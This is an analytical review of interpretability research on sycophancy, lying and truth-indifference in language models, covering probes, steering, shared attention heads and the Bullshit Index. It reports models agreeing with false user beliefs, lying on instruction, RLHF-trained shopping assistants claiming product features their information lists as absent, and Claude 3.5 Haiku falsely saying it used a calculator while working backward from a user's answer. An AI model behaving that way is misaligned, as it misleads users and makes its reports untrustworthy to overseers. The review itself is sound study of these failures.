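A more charitable explanation is that the model treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on much stronger models, two from the GPT-5.6 series plus Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions each model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from a credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was the user's own belief. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source.

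If a model agrees in order to please the user, it should agree less when the user can't see its reply. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and the models agreed about as much in both cases. This is evidence that they weren't seeking the user's approval in the moment. Training on people's approval could still have made them defer out of habit, whether or not the user would see the answer.

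Models that resisted suggestions from users also resisted suggestions from sources described as reliable. On a set where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected many correct suggestions.

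Shapira and colleagues found part of the reason in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified the 1,000 weights (numbers fixed in training) that most supported giving in to users, and set them to zero. The models then gave in less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers selected weights using only examples with reliable sources, they got about a third of the same 1,000. When they repeated the original selection with new examples, they got 70% to 85% of them, which suggests that the two behaviors depend on only some of the same weights.

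If a model answers 1931 because it takes the user's word as good evidence, its answer is partly a sincere error, and it is less clear that the model knew the answer was wrong. A check for prior knowledge can't rule this out, because it shows only what the model says without the user's claim, which is itself new information. In case (c) the model has less reason to trust the user, since the document is usually better evidence than an unsupported assertion.

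### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues asked whether a model distinguishes sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true. The model repeats the user's claim in both cases, so the outputs look alike. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and in the middle layers the directions separated the two kinds with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise was nearly orthogonal to both throughout.

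So the model can detect that the user is wrong, which counts against the idea that it agrees because it misses the error. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. On these easy questions, the model almost never agreed with a false claim unless Vennemeyer and colleagues steered it, so their examples mostly show how it processes a sycophantic reply rather than how it produces one. The two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the claim is true, so the direction that separates them could be a general truth signal.

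Steering is a better test of whether the behaviors are separate. The table gives the average change in the targeted behavior across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviors in parentheses.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 billion parameters | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
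| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Each direction mainly affected its own behavior. In the larger Qwen model, this remained true after Vennemeyer and colleagues removed what each direction shared with the other two.

Steering had less effect on harder questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver's airport. The larger Qwen model agreed with the user's misinformation on these questions 49.8% of the time, and strong steering against sycophantic agreement lowered that to 45.3%. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test the model's knowledge of these topics, so some of the remaining agreement may have been ignorance, which steering could not have corrected.

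### Facts, opinions and motives

There may be more than one kind of agreement. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. Each conversation began with a user's false claim or strong opinion and a reply that corrected or questioned it. The user then pushed back by saying something like "No, that's not right", and the model under study wrote the next reply.

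GPT-5-mini, a different model, wrote the opening exchange, including the first reply. The factual conversations therefore usually contained the right answer, but nobody checked whether the model under study would have given it unprompted. Opinion questions had no right answer, so giving in did not mean knowingly giving a wrong one.

Baez and colleagues trained probes on one of two kinds of sycophancy and tested them on both. They also trained classifiers on the text of the replies alone. The table gives the AUROCs.

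| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Activations, facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Activations, opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Activations, opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Text, facts | Facts | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Text, opinions | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Probes trained on one kind of sycophancy, factual or opinion, detected the other well in Gemma but poorly in Llama. Steering also transferred better in Gemma, where the direction for either kind changed the rates of both by 64 to 82 percentage points. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by up to 59 points, compared with 19 for the factual direction.

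Sycophancy about facts and about opinions may seem to be the same thing in Gemma partly because the wording is similar. A classifier given only the text did almost as well as the probes, and in the published examples Gemma gives in with much the same phrases in both cases, telling the user that they are right to push back or to challenge it. A direction for beginning a reply that way could explain much of the transfer between the two, including the transfer in steering. The difference between them in Llama is harder to explain by wording, although steering factual sycophancy there was not very effective even with its own direction (22 points).

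Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy into three modes by apparent motive: warm agreement to keep the peace, flattery to win approval, and yielding to avoid conflict. They wrote a character description for each mode and a neutral one, and had Gemma-2-9B respond to 948 social situations as each character. With a fifth, anti-sycophantic character added, a language model correctly identified the character from the reply 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Linear probes on Gemma's activations distinguished the modes perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer examined.

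That comparison is unfair because the text classifier used the replies, while the probes used activations from the end of the prompt, just after the model had processed a description of the character. The probes could succeed by detecting which description the prompt contained.

Jain and colleagues tried to rule this out with 80 scenarios that had no character descriptions, and new probes still separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own kind of scenario: a vulnerable person wanted reassurance, agreement could bring promotion, or an angry person threatened retaliation. A probe could tell these apart without detecting anything about sycophancy. Probes trained with the characters were 58% accurate on the new scenarios at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing. They reached this accuracy only after a correction for the overall shift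 that the descriptions caused. Some of what the probes learned carries over to the new scenarios, but the modes are less distinct than perfect separation suggests.

Most of the 948 situations also have no factual answer. In one, a patient named Sarah has doubts about her treatment and must decide whether to raise them with a doctor who has just praised her. Keeping quiet may be cowardly, but it does not contradict a known answer.

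### Why separation is not enough

A linear probe could have perfectly separated the prompts Jain and colleagues trained on, even if the labels had been random. They used about 3,000 prompts, and a layer of Gemma-2-9B produces 3,584 numbers for each token. With that many dimensions, a linear classifier can divide up to 3,585 points into two groups however someone labels them, unless the points are specially arranged.

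Jain and colleagues dealt with that problem by testing on new examples, and Vennemeyer's and Chen's groups did so by comparing their results with those from shuffled labels. Neither check rules out that a probe is detecting some other real difference between the examples, such as topic or wording. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), classifiers that saw only the text beat activation probes by 8.7% on one reasoning model, Falcon-H1R.

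Baez and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish factual from opinion sycophancy perfectly in both of their models. In one of them, Gemma, steering with either direction still changed both behaviors about equally. A probe can therefore separate two behaviors perfectly even when the same steering changes both.

Interventions answer the objection if they can change each behavior without changing the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this with steering, at least on easy questions. Shapira and colleagues add some support from a different method. They removed the weights behind factual sycophancy and found no consistent effect on inflated feedback or on excessive validation of the user's views.

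Warm agreement, flattery and conflict avoidance do not qualify as distinct computations, and seem instead to be different states of largely shared machinery. When Jain and colleagues removed the directions specific to a mode, the effect was less than 7% of the effect of erasing the layer's whole output. Of the 96 attention heads they tested, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for the other modes, and none was specific to flattery or conflict avoidance. Adding the flattery directions to a neutral run reproduced nearly all of that mode's effect, but they did not test whether steering could turn one mode into another.

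### What this means for a single honesty mechanism

The split between agreement and praise has limited relevance here, because telling a user that they are brilliant need not contradict anything the model knows. A mechanism that governed honesty might therefore have no effect on praise.

A single mechanism is harder to reconcile with the difference between a user stating an opinion and a user only expressing doubt. In both cases Llama-3.1-8B abandons an answer that it demonstrably knew, but it does so through largely different early heads. A shared mechanism would have to act where the pathways from those heads converge. The heads that retrieve the answer are one candidate, but they also retrieve it when the model answers honestly, so their involvement in both kinds of false answer would not show that the two have the same cause.

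Some sycophancy could still share a mechanism with other kinds of falsehood. The heads that *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* describes as common to sycophancy and lying might serve only one of these routes. The distance that Ying and colleagues found between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods might also depend on the kind of pressure. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B handle facts and opinions so differently that a result from one kind of sycophancy in one model is a poor guide to other kinds or other models.

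## Output that does not depend on what is true

In case (d), the model writing the brochure has a document that gives 1937, but it writes 1931 because either year reads well. To show that this is why it wrote 1931, researchers have to show that neither the document's date nor the model's own truth signal affected the year it wrote.

In case (a), confabulation, the answer also doesn't depend on the facts, but only because the model has no truth signal to guide it. In (d), the model may have a truth signal that doesn't affect its report. Much of the dispute about whether language models "bullshit" comes from confusing these two cases.

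### Whether all output is bullshit

*ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, set off the current debate. They argue that language models are indifferent to truth, even when their answers are correct, because developers build them to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it. They reason that a model with no intentions does not intend to tell the truth, while a model with intentions would intend to sound convincing, because that is what its developers designed it to do.

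They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also meets Frankfurt's own condition that the speaker tries to mislead the audience about what he is up to. Wyatt, in *Output first*, summarizes their position as the claim that language models are soft bullshitters, and may be hard ones if the models have the right sort of intentions.

This argument applies to everything a model writes, so a model that copies the date 1937 from a reliable document would be bullshitting just as much as one that made up a date. But the purpose of training doesn't determine how the trained model works. Training to predict text can produce a model that keeps track of facts, because doing so often improves its predictions.

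Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, makes a similar point by comparing a language model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. Likewise, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is the one that makes the sentence true. Routledge accepts that models track truth only indirectly, and only as well as their training allows.

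The lying experiments are better evidence against the blanket claim. When Campbell and colleagues told a model to lie, it was wrong so reliably that something inside it must have separated true statements from false ones and affected its answers.

Routledge also objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but is not bullshitting. The objection works against the charge of hard bullshit but has less force against soft bullshit, which Hicks and colleagues defined without any such motive. Routledge (2025) argues in a longer journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, that their case has implausible implications and that earlier replies answered it only partly or not on its own terms.

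In one of those earlier replies, according to Wyatt, Gunkel and Coghlan point out that models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. They would judge the output by flaws such as falsity, exaggeration and shallowness rather than by how the model produced it. Wyatt builds on this by defining an assertion as bullshit if it is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but does not further any of the inquiry's aims. By this standard, a list of five articles that don't exist is bullshit, but a critique that finds real flaws in a draft is not.

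That is a sensible standard for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. But it can't distinguish the five bridge cases, because 1931 is equally useless in all of them to a reader who wants to know when the bridge opened. If the model writing the brochure had happened to pick 1937, the date would meet the standard, even though the model had chosen it with the same disregard for the document.

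### Indifference in the training rewards

DeVilling traces the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common part of post-training. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, and a second model is trained to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. DeVilling argues that people prefer fluent, confident replies and mark down "I don't know", which creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that a reply does not score higher just for being truer.

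Most of the essay's examples are confabulations. In one, a chatbot says that it is 3:47 PM in Tokyo, then replies when challenged that it has no access to the current time. This is confabulation because the chatbot had no information about the time that it could have disregarded.

Another example comes closer to indifference. A model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers, and 35 of them turn out to be right, so its confidence is accurate. But it words every answer as a flat "The answer is X". The model has a useful signal about how reliable it is, and the signal has no influence on the wording. DeVilling proposes a ratio to express the mismatch:

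*Φ = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from evidence*

A value near 1 means the wording fits the evidence, and a value far above 1 means the model is overclaiming. DeVilling admits that nobody has a good way to measure the support yet.

The essay is conceptual and presents no new data. Its weakest step is the inference that truth doesn't affect rewards because they don't explicitly include it. Raters can check some replies and presumably mark down the errors they notice, so truth would raise the reward for those replies and make little difference to the rest. DeVilling also mentions newer methods that reward correct reasoning steps, but objects that none of them explicitly rewards admitting ignorance.

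A reward that took no account of truth could produce a model that ignores its internal truth signal, one that uses the signal to produce answers people want to hear, or one whose signal has deteriorated. To find out which, researchers have to compare the model's statements with what it represents as true.

### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, proposes a way to do this. Unlike Hicks and colleagues, they treat indifference as a matter of degree. They attribute to a model an "effective belief", which is how it internally represents reality, but they don't claim that models believe things as people do.

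The calculation needs two numbers for each statement. One is *p*, the probability that the model gives to the statement being true. The other is *y*, which is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Then

*Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|*

*r = (average p of claims of "true" − average p of claims of "false") / σ × √(q(1 − q))*

Here σ is the standard deviation of *p*, *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true, and *r* is the ordinary correlation between *p* and *y*, which runs from −1 to 1. The vertical bars remove the sign of *r*.

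Suppose there are ten statements, and the model gives five of them a probability of 0.9 and the other five a probability of 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.4. An honest model claims that the first five are true and the other five false, so *q* is 0.5 and the square root is also 0.5. The correlation is

*r = (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.4 × 0.5 = 1*

and the index is 0. The table gives the results for this model and three others.

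| How the model answers | Average *p*, claims of "true" | Average *p*, claims of "false" | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honestly, except for one statement in each group | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| By calling two statements in each group true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| By always saying the opposite of what it believes | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |

The honest model and the liar both score 0, because their reports depend completely on belief. They differ only in the sign of the correlation between belief and report. The index therefore reflects Frankfurt's distinction between lying and indifference to truth. A sincere error also gives a low index. If a model puts a probability of 0.9 on 1931 because its document is wrong, and then reports 1931, it is still reporting what it believes.

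### What the index can confuse

The index measures how closely a model's claims match its beliefs, but it can't show why they do or don't. A model might always repeat the user's opinion without consulting its own beliefs, even if those beliefs are correct. On a long list of statements, half true and half false, its score would then depend entirely on how often the user is right.

| How often the user is right | Correlation | Index | What the model resembles |
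|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | An honest model |
| 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | A mostly honest model |
| Half the time | 0 | 1 | An indifferent model |
| Never | −1 | 0 | A liar |

The model does the same thing in every row. An experimenter who tests it only with mistaken users, as many sycophancy tests do, would conclude that it was lying.

The index can also make a model look indifferent to the truth when it is not. Jayabahu's Gemma model told allies the secret bit and told rivals the reverse. If an experimenter combined equal numbers of answers to allies and rivals, the correlation would be 0 and the index 1, the score for complete indifference, even though every answer depended on the secret bit. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter would have to calculate the index separately for each audience.

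When a model claims that every statement is true, the index is undefined, because there are no claims of "false" to average. This means the index can't be calculated for a sales assistant that says yes to every question, even though it is about as indifferent to truth as a model can be. The index is also undefined for the two models in Jayabahu's experiment that gave every rival the same bit. If a model makes just a few exceptions, the index can be calculated, but it depends heavily on those few answers.

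The scale is also less exact than its end points suggest. A model that picked five of the ten statements at random and called those true could never score above 0.8, because neither group of five can be split evenly. An honest model that always claimed whatever it thought more likely would score about 0.13 instead of 0 if its beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is therefore safer to compare one model's index before and after a change than to read much into a single value.

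### The shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues made such a comparison with Marketplace, a set of 1,200 simulated shopping conversations. The assistant has information about three products, while the customer can see only their prices and asks about a feature. Each conversation has three versions, in which the assistant's information about the cheapest product lists the feature as present, lists it as absent, or does not mention it.

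They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model judged whether each reply claimed that the product had the feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b made this claim.

| The feature in the assistant's information | Claimed as present, before RLHF | Claimed as present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
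| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the information did not mention the feature and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was absent. In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the information did not give the screen type for two of the three sets. Before RLHF, the assistant said so and offered to look for other options. After RLHF, it said that those two sets could potentially deliver deeper blacks and more vibrant colors.

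The last two rows of the table describe different failures. When the information doesn't mention the feature, the assistant has no fact to use, so a positive claim is a confabulation. When the information lists the feature as absent, a positive claim contradicts the prompt and is a knowing misreport. The same training greatly increased both, perhaps only because saying yes earned a reward in both situations.

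An assistant completely indifferent to the facts would have claimed the feature equally often in all three rows. The gap between the first and last rows was about 76 percentage points before RLHF and 30 afterward. The facts therefore still made a substantial difference, and Liang and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call the trained model's behavior "largely indifferent" to them. The experiment also can't show what else influenced the answers. Because the customer always wanted the feature, the model may have been following the customer's wishes or may just have acquired a habit of saying yes.

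The Bullshit Index, calculated on the original 1,200 conversations, rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). "Machine Bullshit" interprets this as a loss of commitment to reporting the truth, not as confusion about what is true. This interpretation depends on the measure of belief, which was the probability of the first token of the model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the feature.

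This probability shows what the model would answer in another format, which does not directly measure what the model represents as true. RLHF could have affected that answer as well. A high index might mean only that the model answers multiple-choice questions differently from how it answers customers. The table is stronger evidence because the researchers set the facts. In the last row they also put the right answer in the prompt, so the assistant had it whatever its multiple-choice probabilities were.

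*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tries to separate belief from commitment by having a model rate each. It prompts the model to give a factually incorrect answer and, in one version, to express maximum certainty. The model then rates how firmly it would defend the answer and, separately, how likely the answer is to be correct. This avoids treating confident wording as belief. But both ratings are also model output, and a model that has just followed an instruction to answer incorrectly might give a low truth rating because of that instruction.

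Liang and colleagues also calculated the index for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on other scenarios, and got 0.952 and 0.987. These high scores are hard to interpret because the calculation used only scenarios in which the facts about the product were unfavorable. When the truth is much the same every time, the model's beliefs have little reason to vary, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation. Liang and colleagues warn that scores so close to the maximum may hide differences. The paper also lists correlations of −0.48 and −0.13 beside the scores, but these would give scores of 0.52 and 0.87. The printed correlations appear to be ten times too large.

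The paper uses "bullshit" for some behavior that the index isn't meant to detect, such as paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. For example, an assistant might praise an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. In Marketplace, paltering became 57.8% more frequent after RLHF, and its estimated harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled. An assistant that selects true statements and leaves out the damaging one must make some use of the facts, so paltering is closer to deception by omission than to indifference.

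All of these models are old by current standards, and some are also small. The figures show that rewarding satisfaction can weaken the link between what a model has been told and what it reports, but they are a poor guide to how weak that link is in newer assistants.

### Calculating, guessing and working backward

An experiment on inputs and outputs can show that a model's output no longer depends on the facts, but not how the model produced that output. In 2025, Anthropic examined this process inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same study that found its "can't answer" features. Anthropic compared three math problems in which the model wrote out its reasoning.

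In the first case, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The trace showed that it computed the square root of 64, which is 8, and used that to reach its answer. Its written reasoning matched this internal calculation.

In the second example, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It gave a number and said it had used a calculator, although it had none. The trace showed no sign of a calculation. Anthropic calls this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

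The third problem used the same cosine, but the user claimed that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model worked backward, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 moved its answer away from 0.8.

The researchers then changed the number the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's written reasoning ended at whatever number the user gave. On the square root problem, the model always arrived at 8, despite some second-guessing. Both lines of reasoning looked like ordinary working, but only the square root answer depended on the arithmetic.

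The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. That doesn't make the reasoning any better, because the model would have written a different cosine if the user had suggested a different answer.

These traces show that a guess and a rationalization can come from different internal paths, but not that the model ignored an answer it had. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not calculate the cosine, so its guess is a confabulation, and when it reasoned backward, it was agreeing with a user's answer that it could not check. The remark about the calculator is a better candidate for indifference, because the model might internally represent that it has no calculator, though nobody tested whether it did.

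The study also shows that the written reasoning reveals little about which process occurred. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that producing such text improves models' answers, but that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside them.

### Why a missing effect is hard to prove

An incomplete trace can show that one path exists without ruling out others. Anthropic's researchers accept that Claude 3.5 Haiku may have been doing calculations they could not see. For example, cosines of arbitrary numbers fall near 1 or −1 more often than near 0, and the model could have used that to improve its guess. The researchers also could not explain with this method why the model paid attention to the user's hint.

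Interventions have a similar weakness. If an experimenter alters a truth signal and the answer stays the same, the signal may play no part in the answer, or the experimenter may have altered it in the wrong place or too weakly. A difference in where or how strongly they intervened probably explains why Ferrando and colleagues could make a small Gemma model refuse and Galeone and colleagues could not. The model may also store the date in several places, so that removing one copy has no effect while the others remain.

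Changing the document avoids these problems, because the experimenter doesn't have to know where the model stores the date. But a small effect can still go unnoticed. Suppose an experimenter changes the date in 100 documents and the year in the brochure never changes. If the document affected 3% of brochures, this would still happen about one time in twenty. If the model always writes the most likely year, the experimenter would also miss a change that made 1931 less likely but left it the most likely year. Measuring the probabilities would help detect such a change.

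Averages can hide larger effects. The document's date might move some brochures toward 1937 and others away from it, and these effects could cancel out. The same would happen to the Bullshit Index if someone combined the Gemma model's answers to allies and rivals.

The facts may also limit an answer without determining it. A model might write 1931 whether the document gives 1937 or 1940, and so appear indifferent, but never write 1931 when the document gives 1787. Such a model uses the document only to keep its date plausible. An experimenter who tried only nearby dates would miss this.

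A null result is more informative if the same change has an effect elsewhere. The experimenter could alter the date in the document, then ask the model when the bridge opened and also ask it for the brochure. If the answer followed the document every time but the brochure almost never did, this would show that the model could read and use the date. The experimenter could then state how large an effect on the brochure the results still allow, which is easier to defend than a claim that there was no effect.

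## Whether lying and sycophancy share components

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), Manav Pandey found that largely the same attention heads respond to a false statement and to a user's false belief. Also in 2026, Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely detect sycophantic lies. These results seem to conflict, but both can be correct, partly because two behaviors can share heads without sharing a direction in the model's activations, and partly because the experiments define lying and sycophancy differently.

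### Comparing heads across tasks

Pandey studied twelve open models from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each task used pairs of prompts built from trivia questions. Applied to the bridge, which opened in 1937, the pairs would be:

- Sycophancy: the user believes that the bridge opened in 1931 and asks whether that is correct. In the matching prompt, the user believes it was 1937.
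- "Factual lying": the prompt asks whether it is true or false that the bridge opened in 1931. The matching prompt asks the same about 1937.
- Instructed lying: the prompt tells the model that it is a dishonest assistant and should assert that the answer is 1931. The matching prompt tells an honest assistant to answer truthfully.

For each task, Pandey ranked every attention head by how much its output differed between the two kinds of prompt, then compared the tops of the rankings. If a model has *N* heads and each list contains the top *K*, two unrelated lists should share about

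*expected overlap = K × K / N*

heads. In the smallest Gemma model, with 15 heads on each list out of 208, that is about one head. The lists for sycophancy and factual lying actually shared 13.

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads on each list | Heads on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 19 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 26 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 |
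| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 |

Across the twelve models, sycophancy and factual lying shared 40% to 87% of their top heads. The overlap with instructed lying was smaller, at 25% to 74%. Important heads tend to cluster in certain layers, which could inflate these figures, so Pandey also compared the overlap with the overlap expected from shuffling the heads within each layer. The overlap remained far above chance in all eight models tested this way.

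A head's output can change a lot without affecting the answer, so Pandey repeated the ranking in three smaller models with activation patching. Sycophancy and factual lying shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 of 15 in the small Qwen model, but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is still more than the 0.2 expected by chance. The evidence for sharing is therefore weakest in the model where researchers know most about the two behaviors separately. Huan and colleagues found their twelve lying heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and Chen and colleagues found heads there that carry a user's opinion.

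Pandey also used path patching, which changes only what one head passes to a particular later head, to test which connections between heads matter. The effects of these connections were strongly correlated across the three tasks (above 0.97 in Gemma-2-2B, and between 0.988 and 0.995 in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from a different developer).

### What happens without the shared heads

When Pandey set the output of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model agreed with users' false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its factual accuracy hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore affect whether the model defers to the user, but they don't store the facts it needs.

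Huan and colleagues stopped a model from lying by switching off the twelve heads they had found. Switching off Pandey's heads made Gemma more willing to endorse a falsehood, so in this model they can't be the override that produces sycophancy, and they look more like part of what restrains it. This fits Pandey's description of them as carrying a signal that a statement is wrong. When Pandey translated the shared direction in Gemma into words, one end favored "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other favored "yup" and "agreed".

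The effect of the shared heads varies between models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false belief in the test set, and zeroing its shared heads lowered that rate by 61 percentage points. Even within Gemma-2-2B, the effect depended on which other heads were active. Pandey disabled all of the model's attention heads, then restored the shared ones in order of importance, and two were enough to bring sycophancy back to its usual level. Heads that restrain agreement in the intact model can evidently produce it when almost all the others are disabled, so a single label such as "error detector" may be too simple.

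The shared heads no longer seem necessary at 70 billion parameters. Pandey replaced the output of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with its average over many prompts. Sycophancy rose by 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17, so there was no clear effect. Pandey attributes this to other heads in a large model that can do the same job. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if the shared heads had only a minor role to begin with.

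The same test on Llama-3.3-70B raised sycophancy by 3 points. Pandey attributes this small effect to the model's low starting rate of 3.5%, which left little room for change. But the rate rose by 27 points when Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from the model's activations, so it had room to rise. The direction affects sycophancy in this model, but these heads may not be its main source.

Other tests did find that the heads have an effect at this size. In both Llama models, taking the heads' outputs from runs with a correct belief and copying them in restored about 13% of the original difference, compared with less than 1% for random heads. Pandey therefore describes the heads as sufficient. They can influence the answer, but most of the difference remains unexplained.

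### Detecting a falsehood or telling one

In the "factual lying" task, the model judges whether a statement is true. Nobody asks it to deceive anyone, so the task involves less than its name suggests. The comparison is between false and true statements, regardless of what the model replies. The sycophancy task similarly compares wrong and right user beliefs, regardless of whether the model agrees with them.

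In both tasks, one prompt contains 1931 and the other contains 1937. A head that responds to a wrong date would rank highly on both lists, even in a model that always corrected the user and never lied. The overlap is good evidence for shared error detection, but it can't show that lying and sycophancy have the same cause.

Chen and colleagues similarly inferred from how Pandey found the heads that they "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion." Both of Pandey's sycophancy prompts contain a user's belief, so any effect on a head that comes only from the user stating a belief will tend to cancel out. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, so their search could find heads that carry the opinion.

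Instructed lying is a better test because the model is told to mislead. However, the prompt supplies the false answer, and inventing one was much of what the lying model did in the experiments by Huan and colleagues. The matching honest prompt is also worded differently and contains no false answer, so some of the heads that respond to this difference may only be picking up an answer suggested in the prompt.

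Heads of that kind exist. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four kinds of hint toward a wrong option: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and a worked example with the wrong label. In three of the five models they examined, resetting eight heads to their state without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hints had changed. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

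An irrelevant fact gives the model no user to please, so these heads seem to have a broader function than sycophancy. If some of them are also among Pandey's shared heads, part of the overlap between sycophancy and instructed lying could come from a general tendency to adopt answers from the prompt. That would support the hypothesis of a shared compliance step. But Gupta and colleagues did not study instructed lying, and the heads they identified had only a modest effect when models answered in their own words.

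### Whether the model agrees despite a signal

Pandey concludes that when these models are sycophantic, they detect the error and agree anyway. This requires the error signal to be present when the model agrees with a false belief. But Gemma-2-2B agreed with false beliefs only 28% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B only 3.5%, so most of the signal in these two models could come from cases where they corrected the user.

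Qwen3-8B provides better evidence because it always agreed with the user. Pandey trained a probe to distinguish wrong from right user beliefs at the end of its prompts, then tested the probe on true and false statements without a user belief, where its AUROC was 0.85. The model's activations therefore marked the user's wrong belief as false even though the model was about to agree with it. The same kind of probe scored 0.83 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.84 on a Mistral model, but only 0.61 on the smallest Qwen model.

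Pandey also used the logit lens to measure how strongly each model favored each answer at each layer, and compared sycophantic trials with the others. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral, the difference between the two groups peaked before the final layer and then shrank. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such peak. Pandey interprets the peak as detection followed by an override.

That interpretation is doubtful. If a model had detected the error equally well in both groups, the groups should look alike partway through and differ most at the end. A larger difference partway through suggests that the model was already processing the sycophantic trials differently. This is closer to what Chen and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, where a stated opinion changed which answer the model retrieved.

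Pandey's results best fit the view that lying and sycophancy share an error detector but override it through separate mechanisms. They don't establish a single honesty mechanism, because that would also have to govern confabulation, and Pandey tested no cases in which the model lacked the answer.

### Sharing heads without sharing directions

An attention head's output depends on its input, so the same head can push the activations in completely different directions in different tasks.

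Pandey's ranking measures the size of the change in a head's output and ignores its direction. Suppose a head's output changes by 5 units along one direction when the user is wrong, and by 5 units at right angles to that direction when the model is told to lie. The head will rank equally highly for both tasks, but a probe trained on the sycophancy direction would not detect the head's response to the instruction to lie.

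The results were similar for opinions. Pandey gave models contested claims with no right answer, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza, and compared agreement with disagreement. In all five models, the top heads for this task overlapped with the other lists far more than chance would predict. But the opinion direction was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual errors, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. Silencing the heads changed agreement with opinions only slightly, raising it in some models and lowering it in others.

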